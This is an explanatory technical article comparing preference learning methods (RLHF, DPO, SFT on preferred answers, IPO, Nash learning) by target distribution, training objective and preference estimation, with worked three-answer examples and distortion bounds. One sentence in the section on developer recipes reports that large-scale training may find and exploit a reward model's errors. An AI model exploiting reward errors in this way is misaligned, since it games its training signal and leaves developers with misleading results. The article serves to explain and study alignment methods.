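# How preference learning methods differ in target distribution, training objective and preference estimation

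## Preference data and the three questions

A language model pretrained on internet text can write fluently, but it does not necessarily give the answers people want. Preference learning narrows that gap by using comparisons, in which a person or another model sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. Training then makes answers like the preferred ones more probable. The best-known method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), helped to produce OpenAI's GPT-4. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) and plain supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the preferred answers use the same comparisons in other ways. Researchers describe these methods in different terms, such as rewards, policies and likelihoods, so it can be hard to see where two of them differ.

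### How comparison data arise

*Preference learning made easy* (Zhang and Ranganath, 2025) breaks a preference dataset down into four probability distributions. The first generates the prompt x. The second and third generate the two answers, y and y′, though in open datasets both answers often come from the same model. The fourth is the preference classifier, p(y ≻ y′ | x), which gives the probability that the labeller prefers y to y′ for prompt x. Each label is a single draw from this classifier.

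Experimenters choose the prompts and the two sources of answers, but they can influence the preference classifier only by choosing whom to ask (crowd workers, doctors, another language model). The judges' opinions then determine the classifier's probabilities. These are probabilities because judges disagree. Some datasets hold rankings instead of single comparisons. In OpenAssistant, a public collection of conversations, each prompt has several ranked answers, and Zhang and Ranganath turn three ranked answers into three pairs.

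In pretraining, the data are samples of the text that the model should imitate. Preference data contain only answers from existing models and a record of which one won, with no samples from the ideal model. Every preference learning method therefore has to construct its target distribution, and methods can construct different ones from the same data.

The construction nearly always begins with the reference model, π_ref, which is the model that preference training starts from. It assigns each possible answer a probability π_ref(y|x), the product of the probabilities of the answer's successive tokens (words or pieces of words). The trained model, π_θ, is the model whose parameters θ change during training. The anchor supplies the answers that the trained model's answers are compared with, and it is often the reference model itself. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (NVIDIA, 2026) describes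 a chat benchmark in which the anchor is a stored answer from an opponent for each of 3,713 prompts. An answer's average preference is the probability that it beats a random answer from the anchor, and a model's win rate is the average of this probability over the model's own answers.

### The Bradley-Terry model and KL divergence

Comparisons concern pairs, but a single score for each answer would be far handier in training. The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, supplies one by assumption. Every answer has a numerical reward r(x,y), and

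p(y ≻ y′ | x) = σ(r(x,y) − r(x,y′)),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function. Equal rewards give a probability of 0.5, a lead of 1 gives 0.73 and a lead of 3 gives 0.95. Only differences count, so adding a constant to all the rewards for a prompt changes nothing. The inverse of σ is the logit, log(p/(1 − p)), which turns a preference probability back into a difference in reward.

The Bradley-Terry model assumes more than a ranking, because it constrains the preference probabilities as well as the order. Suppose A beats B with probability 0.6 (odds of 1.5 to 1) and B beats C with probability 0.7 (odds of 2.33 to 1). Under Bradley-Terry the odds multiply, so A must beat C at 3.5 to 1, a probability of about 0.78. Real judges may prefer A to C only 65 per cent of the time, which would violate the model even though their order of preference is consistent.

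The scale of the rewards also matters. NVIDIA uses the same formula outside training to choose among several attempts at one task. The model grades each attempt between 0 and 1, and the formula converts each pair of grades into a preference probability. Because two grades can differ by at most 1, this probability cannot exceed 0.73, even when one attempt is clearly better.

A second tool, the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how far one probability distribution lies from another:

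KL(p ‖ q) = Σ_y p(y) log( p(y) / q(y) ).

The KL divergence KL(p ‖ q) is zero when p and q agree everywhere and positive otherwise. It is an average over p alone, so the order of p and q matters. For a trained model π_θ and a method's target distribution π*, the reverse KL, KL(π_θ ‖ π*), averages over the model's answers, and the forward KL, KL(π* ‖ π_θ), averages over answers drawn from the target.

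The forward and reverse KL can differ greatly. For example, a target might give some answer a probability of 0.1, while the trained model never produces that answer but otherwise keeps the target's proportions. The reverse KL is then log(1/0.9), about 0.105, but the forward KL is infinite.

### Three methods in outline

Classic RLHF, as Lambert, in *Lecture 6*, of an online course on the subject, sets it out, has three steps. Developers collect comparisons. They fit a reward model to them, a network that outputs r(x,y). Then the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO) shifts the language model towards higher scores. A penalty of β times KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref) holds the trained model near the reference model. All this is laborious. *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, gives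 the computing bill for an early OpenAI system as 4.9 petaflop/s-days for SFT and 60 for the PPO stage, and even those figures leave out part of the cost. (One petaflop/s-day is a day's work at 10^15 operations a second.)

DPO trains the model on a fixed set of chosen and rejected answers, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. It scores each answer by β log(π_θ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)), which measures how much the answer's probability has risen or fallen relative to the reference model. Training widens the gap between the chosen and rejected answers' scores. The score is called the implicit reward because it takes the place of the reward. Rafailov and colleagues published DPO in May 2023. By Lambert's account, many groups were then struggling to reproduce RLHF, and most openly available "aligned" models had gone through SFT only. Many variants followed, and in *Direct Alignment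 Algorithms*, Lambert uses the title as the name for the whole family.

SFT on preferred answers is simpler still. Developers discard the losing answer in each pair and train the model to reproduce the winning one, using the same next-token loss as in pretraining, with no reward and no β. SFT also refers to an earlier stage, in which a model imitates demonstrations by people or other models. Most reference models have gone through that stage before developers use any comparisons.

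### What developers use

Most recipes that developers documented in 2025 and 2026 mix methods. *WildTrace* (2026) gives SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning as the typical ingredients. But the reinforcement learning is often no longer RLHF. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which *OLMo-Detect* (2026) defines by contrast with RLHF, replaces the learned reward model with a fixed rule. For example, a solution to a maths problem earns a reward if the final answer is right. *Smaller Models are Natural Explorers for Policy-Level Diversity in GRPO* (2026) describes a gradual shift towards RLVR. One motive is distrust of reward models. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), DeepSeek trained its R1-Zero model of January 2025 without one because large-scale training may find and exploit the reward model's errors.

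The clearest recent example of DPO is *Olmo 3* (2025), an open model from the Allen Institute for AI trained with SFT, then DPO, then RLVR. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) puts the DPO data for the chat version at about 260,000 pairs and notes that the final stage has no KL penalty. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that in 125,000 of these pairs, the chosen answer comes from a large model, Qwen3-32B, and the rejected one from a very small model, Qwen3-0.6B. The labels in those pairs therefore depend on which model wrote each answer rather than on a judge's assessment.

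Pairs that match a large model's answer with a small model's still define a kind of preference classifier. If the two answers are shuffled, the classifier gives the probability that the large model wrote y and the small one wrote y′, rather than the reverse. By Bayes' rule, this probability is exactly a Bradley-Terry model with reward log p_large(y|x) − log p_small(y|x). Training on these pairs therefore teaches a preference for answers that are more likely under the large model relative to the small one.

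Other developers combine the methods differently. Lambert's lecture lists SmolLM3 and Liquid AI's LFM2, both from 2025, among the models with a DPO stage. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano Omni* (2026) pairs DPO with a second loss that classifies individual answers as good or bad, followed by four rounds of reinforcement learning. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) instead uses RLHF and a stricter form of fine-tuning on preferred answers. For the chat portion of its SFT data, NVIDIA sampled several answers to each prompt and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. It later trained a specialised chat model through several rounds of RLHF, using a reward model that takes two answers together as input, and then transferred the skills of this and other specialised models to the final model. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (October 2026) again uses RLHF alongside RLVR.

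Lambert thinks that DPO produces a solid model but not the best one, and that most laboratories have the engineers to do something else. This is one practitioner's opinion. The published recipes come mainly from developers of open models, and much less information is available about the strongest closed models.

### The three questions

RLHF, DPO and SFT differ in several respects at once, so a bare comparison of their results says little about which difference mattered. In an appendix to their paper, Zhang and Ranganath, both of New York University, separate the differences into three design choices, which one can put as questions:

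1. Which distribution over answers would the method produce if training succeeded completely, with unlimited data and a model able to represent the result? This is the method's target distribution, π*.
2. Does the training loss measure how close the model is to that target, or does it measure something else?
3. How does the method estimate the preference classifier?

Their table answers the questions for four methods. The version below omits x, since every entry refers to a single prompt.

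| Method | Target distribution (unnormalised) | Training objective | Preference classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL-regularised win rate optimisation | π_ref(y) · exp( (1/β) E[h(p(y ≻ y′))] ) | KL(π_θ ‖ π*) | any estimate p̂ |
| RLHF | π_ref(y) · exp( (1/β) E[logit p(y ≻ y′)] ) | KL(π_θ ‖ π*) | estimated reward r̂, with Bradley-Terry |
| DPO | π_ref(y) · exp( (1/β) E[logit p(y ≻ y′)] ) | KL(p ‖ p_θ) | implicit reward, with Bradley-Terry |
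| SFT on preferred answers | π_ref(y) · E[p(y ≻ y′)] | KL(π* ‖ π_θ) | none needed |

Every target is the reference model's probability for an answer multiplied by a factor that grows with the answer's success against the anchor, then divided by the sum of these products over all answers so that the results are probabilities. E is the average over answers y′ from the anchor, and h is an increasing function that the developer picks, such as the identity, the logarithm or the logit. When h is the identity, E gives the average preference. A smaller β makes the reweighting stronger.

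The top row describes a family of methods. Some maximise win rate minus the KL penalty, and others do the same with a variant of win rate in which h transforms the preference probabilities before averaging. Zhang and Ranganath treat win rate as central because they believe it is the only measure of a model that preference data support without further assumptions. RLHF is the member of the family with h = logit and a Bradley-Terry reward model.

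The DPO row has the same target as RLHF, but its objective compares preference probabilities instead of distributions over answers. Here p is the true preference classifier and p_θ is the one the trained model implies. p_θ(y ≻ y′) is σ applied to the implicit reward of y minus that of y′. The divergence is an average over the pairs in the dataset.

SFT uses the average preference as the factor. It needs no estimate of the classifier because the labels already determine which answers it trains on. Its entry holds only if both answers in each pair come from the reference model. With pairs like those of Olmo 3, which come from the two Qwen models, the target of SFT would be the large Qwen model.

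Zhang and Ranganath also state an ideal for each column. The target should place more probability on answers that people prefer more. The objective should aim directly at the target. The estimate of the preference classifier should be as accurate as possible.

These ideals can conflict. A small β concentrates the target on the highest-rated answers, which meets the ideal for targets, but when the ratings come from an imperfect estimate, some answers will be rated highly by mistake. A main purpose of the KL penalty is to limit the damage from such errors.

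### One prompt, three answers

Zhang and Ranganath use a small example in another appendix, with one prompt and three possible answers, A, B and C. The reference model gives them probabilities of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4. Judges prefer A to B with probability 0.9 (odds of 9 to 1) and B to C with probability 0.6 (odds of 1.5 to 1). The Bradley-Terry model holds, so the odds of A against C are 9 × 1.5 = 13.5 to 1, a probability of 0.931. If the reward of C is set to zero, the reward of B is log 1.5 and the reward of A is log 13.5.

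| Answer | Reference probability | Reward | Beats A | Beats B | Beats C | Average preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 2.603 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.931 | 0.872 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.405 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.500 |
| C | 0.4 | 0 | 0.069 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.407 |

The last column uses the reference model as the anchor and counts an answer compared with itself as one half. For A the sum is 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.931 = 0.872. For B it is 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.500, and for C it is 0.1 × 0.069 + 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.407. Weighted by the reference probabilities, these values average to one half, as they must when a model is compared with itself.

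Average preferences depend on the anchor, but rewards do not. B's average preference is 0.500 because its small advantage over the common answer C exactly offsets its large disadvantage against the rare answer A. If the anchor gave all three answers equally often, the average preferences for A, B and C would be 0.777, 0.400 and 0.323.

The reference model ranks B and C correctly but rarely produces A, by far the best answer, and this also affects the preference data. If both answers in each pair come from the reference model, 42 per cent of the pairs contain the same answer twice. Of the remaining pairs, 69 per cent compare B with C, and only 31 per cent include A. Most of the informative labels are therefore for comparisons between the two weaker answers.

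## Win rate as the measure of success

RLHF, DPO and SFT minimise different losses, so judging which method produced the better model requires a measure that applies to any model, however it was trained. Researchers have used several, including win rate, average reward and the share of answer pairs that a model ranks correctly. Zhang and Ranganath argue that preference data on their own support only win rate, or a version of it that transforms the preference probabilities. Their argument consists of a definition and a short proof, and most of the points a critic might dispute are in the definition.

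### Two conditions and a proof

Let φ be a measure that takes a model π, an anchor, a distribution of prompts and a preference classifier, and returns a number. Zhang and Ranganath call φ "grounded" in the preference data if it meets two conditions.

Preference-consistency concerns the simplest case, with a single prompt x, a model that always answers y and an anchor that always answers y′. The measure must then equal

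φ = h( p(y ≻ y′ | x) )

for some strictly increasing function h. A measure without this property could give a high score to a model that only ever produces the answer people reject.

Prevalence-consistency concerns mixtures. If a model behaves like π₁ with probability a and like π₂ with probability b = 1 − a, its score must be the same weighted average of their scores:

φ(aπ₁ + bπ₂) = a φ(π₁) + b φ(π₂).

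The same rule must hold for mixtures of prompt distributions and of anchors, so that each comparison counts in proportion to how often it would occur. Otherwise the measure would weight answers differently from how often the model produces them, or misrepresent the chosen prompts or anchor.

Proposition 3.3 of the paper states that φ meets both conditions if and only if

φ(π) = E_x E_{y∼π} E_{y′∼anchor} [ h( p(y ≻ y′ | x) ) ].

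The proof uses the fact that any discrete distribution is a mixture of distributions that each put all their probability on one item. Prevalence-consistency therefore turns φ into a weighted sum over single prompts, then over single answers from the model, then over single answers from the anchor. Each remaining term has one prompt and two fixed answers, so it equals h(p(y ≻ y′ | x)) by preference-consistency. The weights are the probabilities of the prompt and the two answers, so the sum is an expectation. Conversely, an expectation is linear in each of the three distributions, so the formula meets both conditions. The proof requires h to be the same function for every prompt and pair, since otherwise a measure could favour some prompts over others.

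When h is the identity, the formula gives ordinary win rate. An evaluator can estimate this by sampling an answer from the model and one from the anchor, asking a judge which is better, and averaging the results over many pairs. Other choices of h give what Zhang and Ranganath call h-win rates, which are harder to estimate because a single label does not reveal the logarithm or logit of a probability. Ordinary win rate also does not require a Bradley-Terry assumption. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026), which concerns systems that generate several answers and keep the best, notes that the data need only determine the preference probabilities for the relevant answers.

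### Measures that fail

*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024), by Zhang, Ranganath and five colleagues, studies ranking accuracy, the share of pairs in a fixed dataset for which the model gives the preferred answer a higher probability than the rejected one. Ranking accuracy violates prevalence-consistency because it weights every pair equally, whether the model produces those answers often or almost never.

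In the three-answer example, the model with the higher ranking accuracy has the lower win rate against the reference model. A model that gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.35, 0.33 and 0.32 ranks all three pairs correctly and has a win rate of 0.601. A model with probabilities of 0.80, 0.09 and 0.11 ranks B and C the wrong way round, so its ranking accuracy is two thirds, but its win rate is 0.788. The 2024 paper treats human win rate as the gold standard and does not recommend ranking accuracy as a measure of quality. It also warns that human judgements are expensive and that the size and make-up of the worker pool can bias them.

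Average reward, E[r(x,y)] over the model's own answers, weights each answer by how often the model gives it. Under Bradley-Terry, the logit of p(y ≻ y′ | x) is r(x,y) − r(x,y′), so the logit win rate is the model's average reward minus the anchor's. The anchor's average does not depend on the model, so average reward and logit win rate always rank models identically.

This equivalence fails when preferences don't follow the Bradley-Terry model. In the earlier example, A beats B with probability 0.6, B beats C with probability 0.7 and A beats C with probability only 0.65, and no set of rewards fits all three probabilities. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that a Bradley-Terry fit with unlimited data and a reward that can be set independently for each answer still ranks answers by their average preference, with the distribution that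 supplied the compared answers as the anchor. (Voting theorists call this ranking the Borda rule.) But a model's average reward also depends on the sizes of the gaps between rewards, which the ranking does not determine.

### The choice of h and of the anchor

Proposition 3.3 does not specify h or the anchor, and either choice can change which of two models scores higher. The three-answer example can illustrate this with one model that always answers B and another that answers A 18 per cent of the time and C otherwise.

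| Measure | Always B | A 18%, C 82% |
|---|---|---|
| Win rate against the reference model | 0.500 | 0.491 |
| Logit win rate against the reference model | −0.058 | 0.005 |
| Win rate against an anchor that gives A, B and C equally often | 0.400 | 0.405 |

The model that always answers B has the higher ordinary win rate against the reference model. Switching to the logit reverses the order, because the logit stretches probabilities near 0 and 1 and so gives more weight to A's large wins. Changing the anchor also reverses the order.

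These reversals occur even though Bradley-Terry holds exactly in the example. Zhang and Ranganath prove that under Bradley-Terry the optimum is the same for every h and every anchor. The optimal model gives only the highest-reward answers, which here means always answering A. Real training stops short of this optimum, partly because of the KL penalty, and the proposition does not establish how to rank the imperfect models that result. Preference data also do not determine which h or anchor is right, so the evaluator still has to choose one measure from the family that Zhang and Ranganath identify.

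### Correspondence and consistency

Zhang and Ranganath set two requirements for a training objective O(θ), where higher values are better. Let φ(θ) be the h-win rate of the model with parameters θ.

Win rate correspondence means that any improvement in the objective improves win rate:

O(θ) > O(θ′) implies φ(θ) > φ(θ′).

Win rate consistency means that the best model by the objective also has the highest possible win rate:

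if θ* maximises O, then φ(θ*) = max φ(θ).

Correspondence matters during training, when developers must decide which partly optimised model is better. Consistency concerns only the optimum, so an objective can be consistent and still rank partly optimised models badly.

A method that maximises h-win rate directly has both properties, since O and φ are then the same function. With a penalty, the objective becomes φ(θ) − βD(θ), where D is the divergence from the reference model, and only weaker versions survive. Regularised correspondence means that a better objective brings either a higher win rate or a smaller divergence. Regularised consistency means that the optimum has the highest win rate among all models that are no further from the reference model than it is. (A rival with a higher win rate and no greater divergence would have a higher objective, so the optimum would not be the optimum.)

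According to Zhang and Ranganath, Nash learning from human feedback trains a model against an opponent that is also trained to win.

| Method | Correspondence | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF | yes (regularised form with a KL penalty) | yes (regularised form with a KL penalty) |
| Nash learning | yes (regularised form with a KL penalty) | yes (regularised form with a KL penalty) |
| DPO | no | regularised form only |
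| SFT on preferred answers | no | no |

RLHF deserves this credit only for the logit variant of win rate. In the table of two models above, moving from "always B" to the mixture of A and C raises average reward but lowers ordinary win rate. The credit also assumes that the preference classifier is given. In practice, RLHF uses a fitted reward model, so improving its objective improves win rate as estimated by that model.

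### What linearity excludes

The proof depends mainly on prevalence-consistency, which is a stronger condition than its motivation supports. Zhang and Ranganath want a measure to reflect how often prompts and answers occur, but many nonlinear measures do this. For example, the tenth percentile of a model's win rates across prompts depends on how common each prompt is and uses only the preference data and the chosen distributions, yet the definition excludes it.

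The same condition also rules out worst-case measures. Suppose two prompts are equally common. One model wins 60 per cent of comparisons on both, while another wins 95 per cent on one and 30 per cent on the other. Win rate favours the second model, by 62.5 per cent to 60 per cent. A developer concerned about the prompts on which a model does badly would choose the first, and could do so from the same data.

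There is a good argument for linearity in ordinary cases. When h is the identity, win rate measures how often a randomly chosen judge would prefer the model's answer to the anchor's. This is a natural measure for a service that handles many separate, minor requests, but less natural where a rare bad answer does serious harm.

Because win rate is linear, it also doesn't reward diversity. A model's win rate is a weighted average of the average preferences of its answers, so no mixture of answers can beat the best single one. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) gives an example in which two groups of judges, almost equal in size, favour different answers. Without a KL penalty, both RLHF and Nash learning always give the answer with slightly more support, and a tiny shift in opinion would make them always give the other. A KL penalty preserves some variety, but that variety comes from the reference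 model and doesn't depend on how opinion divides. The paper proposes that a model should instead represent the groups in proportion to their size.

### When judges disagree

A preference probability combines the choices of all labellers, so a probability of one half may mean that nobody cares which answer they get, or that two equal groups have strong and opposite preferences. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) gives an example in which the majority's choice leaves people worse off on average. In it, 70 per cent of people gain 1 unit of utility from an answer, relative to an alternative, and the other 30 per cent lose 10. If each person's choices follow their own Bradley-Terry model, the answer wins 51 per cent of comparisons but lowers average utility by 2.3 units.

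In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) worked out how large such losses can become. In their model, each person i assigns every answer y a utility u_i(y) between 0 and 1 and prefers y to y′ with probability σ(η(u_i(y) − u_i(y′))). A larger η means that people's choices follow their utilities more reliably. (They call this parameter β, but it is unrelated to the KL penalty.) A method's distortion is the highest average utility that any permitted model could achieve, divided by the average utility of the model the method produces, in the worst case over populations. The lowest possible distortion is 1, which means that the method always produces a model with the highest achievable average utility.

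Some distortion is unavoidable. Suppose people choose a worthless answer over an ideal one 1 per cent of the time, so that η is log 99, about 4.6. Let 18.7 per cent of people value one special answer at 1 and all others at 0. The remaining 81.3 per cent value the special answer at 0 and every other answer at 0.1. The minority choose the special answer 99 per cent of the time. The majority's preference is so weak that they still choose it 38.7 per cent of the time. The special answer therefore wins 0.187 × 0.99 + 0.813 × 0.387 = 0.50 of its comparisons, and all other pairs are ties. Every model then has a win rate of one half against every anchor, even though the special answer has an average utility of 0.187, which is 2.3 times the others' 0.081.

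The comparisons would look the same whichever answer was the special one, so no method can find it except by luck. Gölz and colleagues use this construction to prove that, with one comparison per person and many possible answers, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(η/2) · (1 + e^(−η)) / (1 − e^(−η)),

which is 2.34 when η is 4.6 and close to η/2 when η is large.

The bound above also limits how misleading win rate can be. It equals L/ℓ, where L = ¼ is the slope of σ at zero and ℓ = (σ(η) − ½)/η is its average slope between 0 and η. For utilities u and v between 0 and 1, σ(η(u − v)) − ½ is at most η(Lu − ℓv). Averaging this inequality over people and answers shows that a model that wins at least half its comparisons with an anchor has at least ℓ/L times the anchor's average utility. When η is 4.6, this is 1/2.34, or 43 per cent, so beating a weak anchor guarantees little. Nash learning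 looks for a model that no permitted opponent beats more than half the time. The model with the highest average utility is one of those opponents, so Nash learning achieves the best possible distortion.

For RLHF the results are worse. DPO is equivalent to it in this analysis, which assumes unlimited data.

| Method | No limit on divergence from the reference model | With a KL limit |
|---|---|---|
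| Best any method can guarantee | about η/2 | about η/2 |
| Nash learning | about η/2 | about η/2 |
| RLHF and DPO | at least about η, at most of order η² | grows at least exponentially with η |

The exponential result comes from a mismatch between the comparison data and the reference model. The reward is fitted to average preferences against answers that the reference model rarely produces. Take three answers, D, E and F. Nearly everyone values F most, D slightly and E not at all, while a tiny minority values only E. Most comparisons in the data are between F and either D or E. D and E usually lose, but the minority's votes give E slightly more wins than D. E therefore gets a higher fitted reward, although D has far greater average utility. If the reference model almost never produces F, and the KL limit prevents the trained model from producing it much more often, RLHF makes the trained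 model put nearly all its probability on E. Most people would choose D over E in a direct comparison, so win rate against this reference model would have ranked D higher.

Gölz and colleagues left open what happens when the compared answers come from the reference model itself. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, 2026) addresses this case for RLHF that clips extreme reward values before the reinforcement learning stage. If both answers in each pair are independent samples from the reference model, the distortion grows only in proportion to η, the same order as for Nash learning. The most alarming result therefore no longer applies to developers who collect comparisons this way. The finding does not cover training on pairs that other models wrote, as in Olmo 3.

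All these bounds describe worst cases, and losses were much smaller in one test with human ratings. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, simulated comparisons from 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees and measured distortion separately for six overlapping groups. For the worst-served group, Nash learning had an average distortion of 1.28. A method that could serve groups differently reduced this to 1.08. Choosing a coffee at random gave 1.12, better than Nash learning, because Nash learning raised average welfare across the whole population but lowered it for several groups. Choosing among four coffees is much simpler than choosing among open-ended texts, so the size of these losses may not carry over to language models.

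### Standards that need more information

Zhang and Ranganath can reply that preference data do not contain average utility. The impossibility result of Gölz and colleagues supports this reply. In the example with the special answer, no analysis of the comparisons could recover average utility. Halpern and colleagues explain that the problem arises even with two answers, unless each person's choice probability is a linear function of the difference in utility.

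Proposals for doing better therefore add an assumption, require more information or set a stricter aim. Aouad and colleagues assume that individual utilities are spread symmetrically around the average. Under that assumption, an answer that beats another in more than half of their comparisons also has the higher average utility, and their method recovers the correct order. In simulations that did not impose symmetry, the method reduced disagreement with the population's true preferences from 12 to 8 per cent. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct alignment with heterogeneous preferences*, conclude that average reward across types of user is the best aim for a single model, but that pursuing it requires additional information about the annotators. Farajzadeh, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastically Dominant Preference Optimization*, aim more strictly for an improvement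 for every user.

This reply applies to average utility, but not to the tenth percentile or the worst prompt, which need no outside information. The reply also depends on what a preference dataset records, and Zhang and Ranganath's definition does not include who gave each label. Halpern and colleagues report that, under mild structural conditions, two comparisons from each person are enough to recover how preferences are distributed across the population. A developer could then optimise any chosen measure of welfare, including one that gives extra weight to the people a model serves worst.

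## Targets that reweight the reference model exponentially

A model that maximises win rate alone can give the same top-rated answer every time. Adding a penalty of β times the KL divergence from the reference model makes the optimum a distribution over many answers, which has a closed form. RLHF and DPO have a target of this form, as do several related methods that convert preference probabilities into weights differently.

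### Deriving the target

Fix a prompt, and write g(y) for the average of h(p(y ≻ y′)) over answers y′ from the anchor. The penalised objective for a model π is

J(π) = Σ_y π(y) g(y) − β Σ_y π(y) log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ).

Both sums are averages over the model's own answers, so they combine into one. Taking out a factor of −β and writing g(y)/β as the logarithm of exp(g(y)/β) gives

J(π) = −β Σ_y π(y) log( π(y) / [π_ref(y) exp(g(y)/β)] ).

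This would be a KL divergence if the terms in square brackets summed to 1 over all answers. Call their actual sum Z, and divide by it to get a probability distribution:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(g(y)/β) / Z.

Replacing the bracket with Z π*(y) and moving log Z outside the sum leaves

J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*).

Z depends on the reference model, the preferences and β, but not on π. The KL divergence is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the only optimum. The maximum of the objective is β log Z, and every other model scores below it by β times its reverse KL from the target. Zhang and Ranganath derive the same identity, which gives both the target and the training objective of KL-regularised win rate optimisation. With many prompts, the objective is an average over prompts, each with its own Z and target.

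*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* reaches the same target with a Lagrange multiplier, and that route gives a useful check. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) sets the derivative of the objective to zero, which implies that at the optimum

g(y) − β log( π(y) / π_ref(y) )

has the same value for every answer. If one answer had a higher value than another, moving a little probability to it would improve the objective.

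### The target that RLHF and DPO share

To get RLHF, let h be the logit and assume Bradley-Terry, so that g(y) is r(y) minus the anchor's average reward. That average is the same for every y, and it cancels when Z normalises the distribution. The target is

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β),

and the anchor has dropped out of it.

In the three-answer example with β = 1, the weight of A is its reference probability times exp(2.603), which is 0.1 × 13.5 = 1.35. The weights of B and C are 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75 and 0.4 × 1 = 0.4. Dividing each weight by their sum, 2.5, gives the target (0.54, 0.30, 0.16) for A, B and C. As a check, r(y) − log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) equals log 2.5, about 0.916, for all three answers.

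The reference model has an average reward of 0.463 and no penalty, so it scores 0.453 below the maximum, which by the identity is its reverse KL from the target. A model that always answers A has the highest possible win rate, but at this β it scores lower than the reference model. Its reward is 2.603 and its penalty is log 10, for a score of 0.300.

DPO comes from solving the same equation for the reward:

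r(y) = β log( π*(y) / π_ref(y) ) + β log Z.

Nobody can compute Z for a language model, because it is a sum over every possible text. But Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between two rewards, in which β log Z cancels:

p(y ≻ y′) = σ( β log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) − β log(π*(y′)/π_ref(y′)) ).

Rafailov and colleagues replaced π* with the trained model and fitted the resulting probabilities to the labels. A model that reproduces the true preference probability for every pair of answers must be π*. In the example, the target multiplies the reference probability of A by 5.4 and that of B by 0.6, and the ratio of these factors, 5.4/0.6, gives the correct odds of 9 to 1.

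RLHF and DPO agree in this way even when Bradley-Terry is false. Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, observe that each reward function r has its own target. The loss from fitting r to the comparisons equals the DPO loss of that target, so if the best-fitting rewards are finite, they lead to the same model as the best DPO solution. But when Bradley-Terry fails, the fitted reward need not match the average logit, so the entries for RLHF and DPO in Zhang and Ranganath's table depend on the assumption.

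### Other choices of h

Azar and colleagues call their general objective ΨPO. It is the penalised h-win rate above, with Ψ for h and τ for β. Taking the identity for h gives the target of their own method, identity preference optimisation (IPO):

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp( average preference of y / β ).

"A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences" introduced IPO because the logit magnifies tiny differences between preference probabilities near certainty. Raising a probability from 0.98 to 0.99 counts for about as much as raising another from 0.50 to 0.67. At a probability of exactly 1 the logit is infinite, so if one answer always beats another, the RLHF target gives the loser a probability of zero, however large β is.

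In the simplest example, two answers are equally likely under the reference model, and judges always prefer the first. The average preferences are 0.75 and 0.25, because each answer is compared with itself half the time, and a self-comparison counts as 0.5. The IPO target then gives the first answer a probability of σ(0.5/β), which is 0.62 at β = 1 and 0.993 at β = 0.1, so the penalty for departing from the reference model still has an effect. Average preferences lie between 0 and 1, so the IPO target can never change the ratio of two answers' probabilities from its value under the reference model by more than a factor of exp(1/β).

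Small samples often make preferences look unanimous, which they rarely are. If an answer wins 80 per cent of comparisons, three independent labels will all favour it about half the time, and an estimate that matches those labels exactly will put its chance of winning at 100 per cent. Azar and colleagues suggest that this is less of a problem for RLHF in practice because developers regularise the reward model, which keeps its rewards finite.

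The table below gives the targets in the three-answer example for three choices of h. Win rates are against the reference model, which is also the anchor.

| h | β | A | B | C | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| logit | 1 | 0.540 | 0.300 | 0.160 | 0.686 |
| log | 1 | 0.186 | 0.496 | 0.318 | 0.540 |
| identity | 1 | 0.144 | 0.495 | 0.361 | 0.520 |
| logit | 0.1 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.872 |
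| log | 0.1 | 0.990 | 0.009 | 0.001 | 0.869 |
| identity | 0.1 | 0.863 | 0.104 | 0.033 | 0.818 |

At β = 1 the logit target looks far better than the identity target, mostly because of a difference in scale. The rewards of A and C differ by 2.603, while their average preferences differ by only 0.466, so the same β keeps the identity target much closer to the reference model. Reducing β to about 0.174 changes the identity target to (0.537, 0.315, 0.148), which is exactly as far from the reference model as the logit target at β = 1, and both then have a win rate of 0.686. A fair comparison between choices of h therefore has to fix the divergence from the reference model rather than β.

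### What happens without the penalty

Without a penalty, every increasing h has the same optimum if Bradley-Terry holds (Zhang and Ranganath, Proposition 4.1). Under Bradley-Terry, h(p(y ≻ y′)) equals h(σ(r(y) − r(y′))), which increases with r(y) for any y′. The answer with the highest reward therefore maximizes this value for every y′, and so also maximizes its average for every anchor.

Without a penalty, if several answers tie for the highest reward, any mixture of them is optimal. As β shrinks towards zero, the penalised targets approach one particular mixture, the reference model restricted to the best answers, with those answers in their original proportions. A very small penalty can therefore lead to a different solution than no penalty at all.

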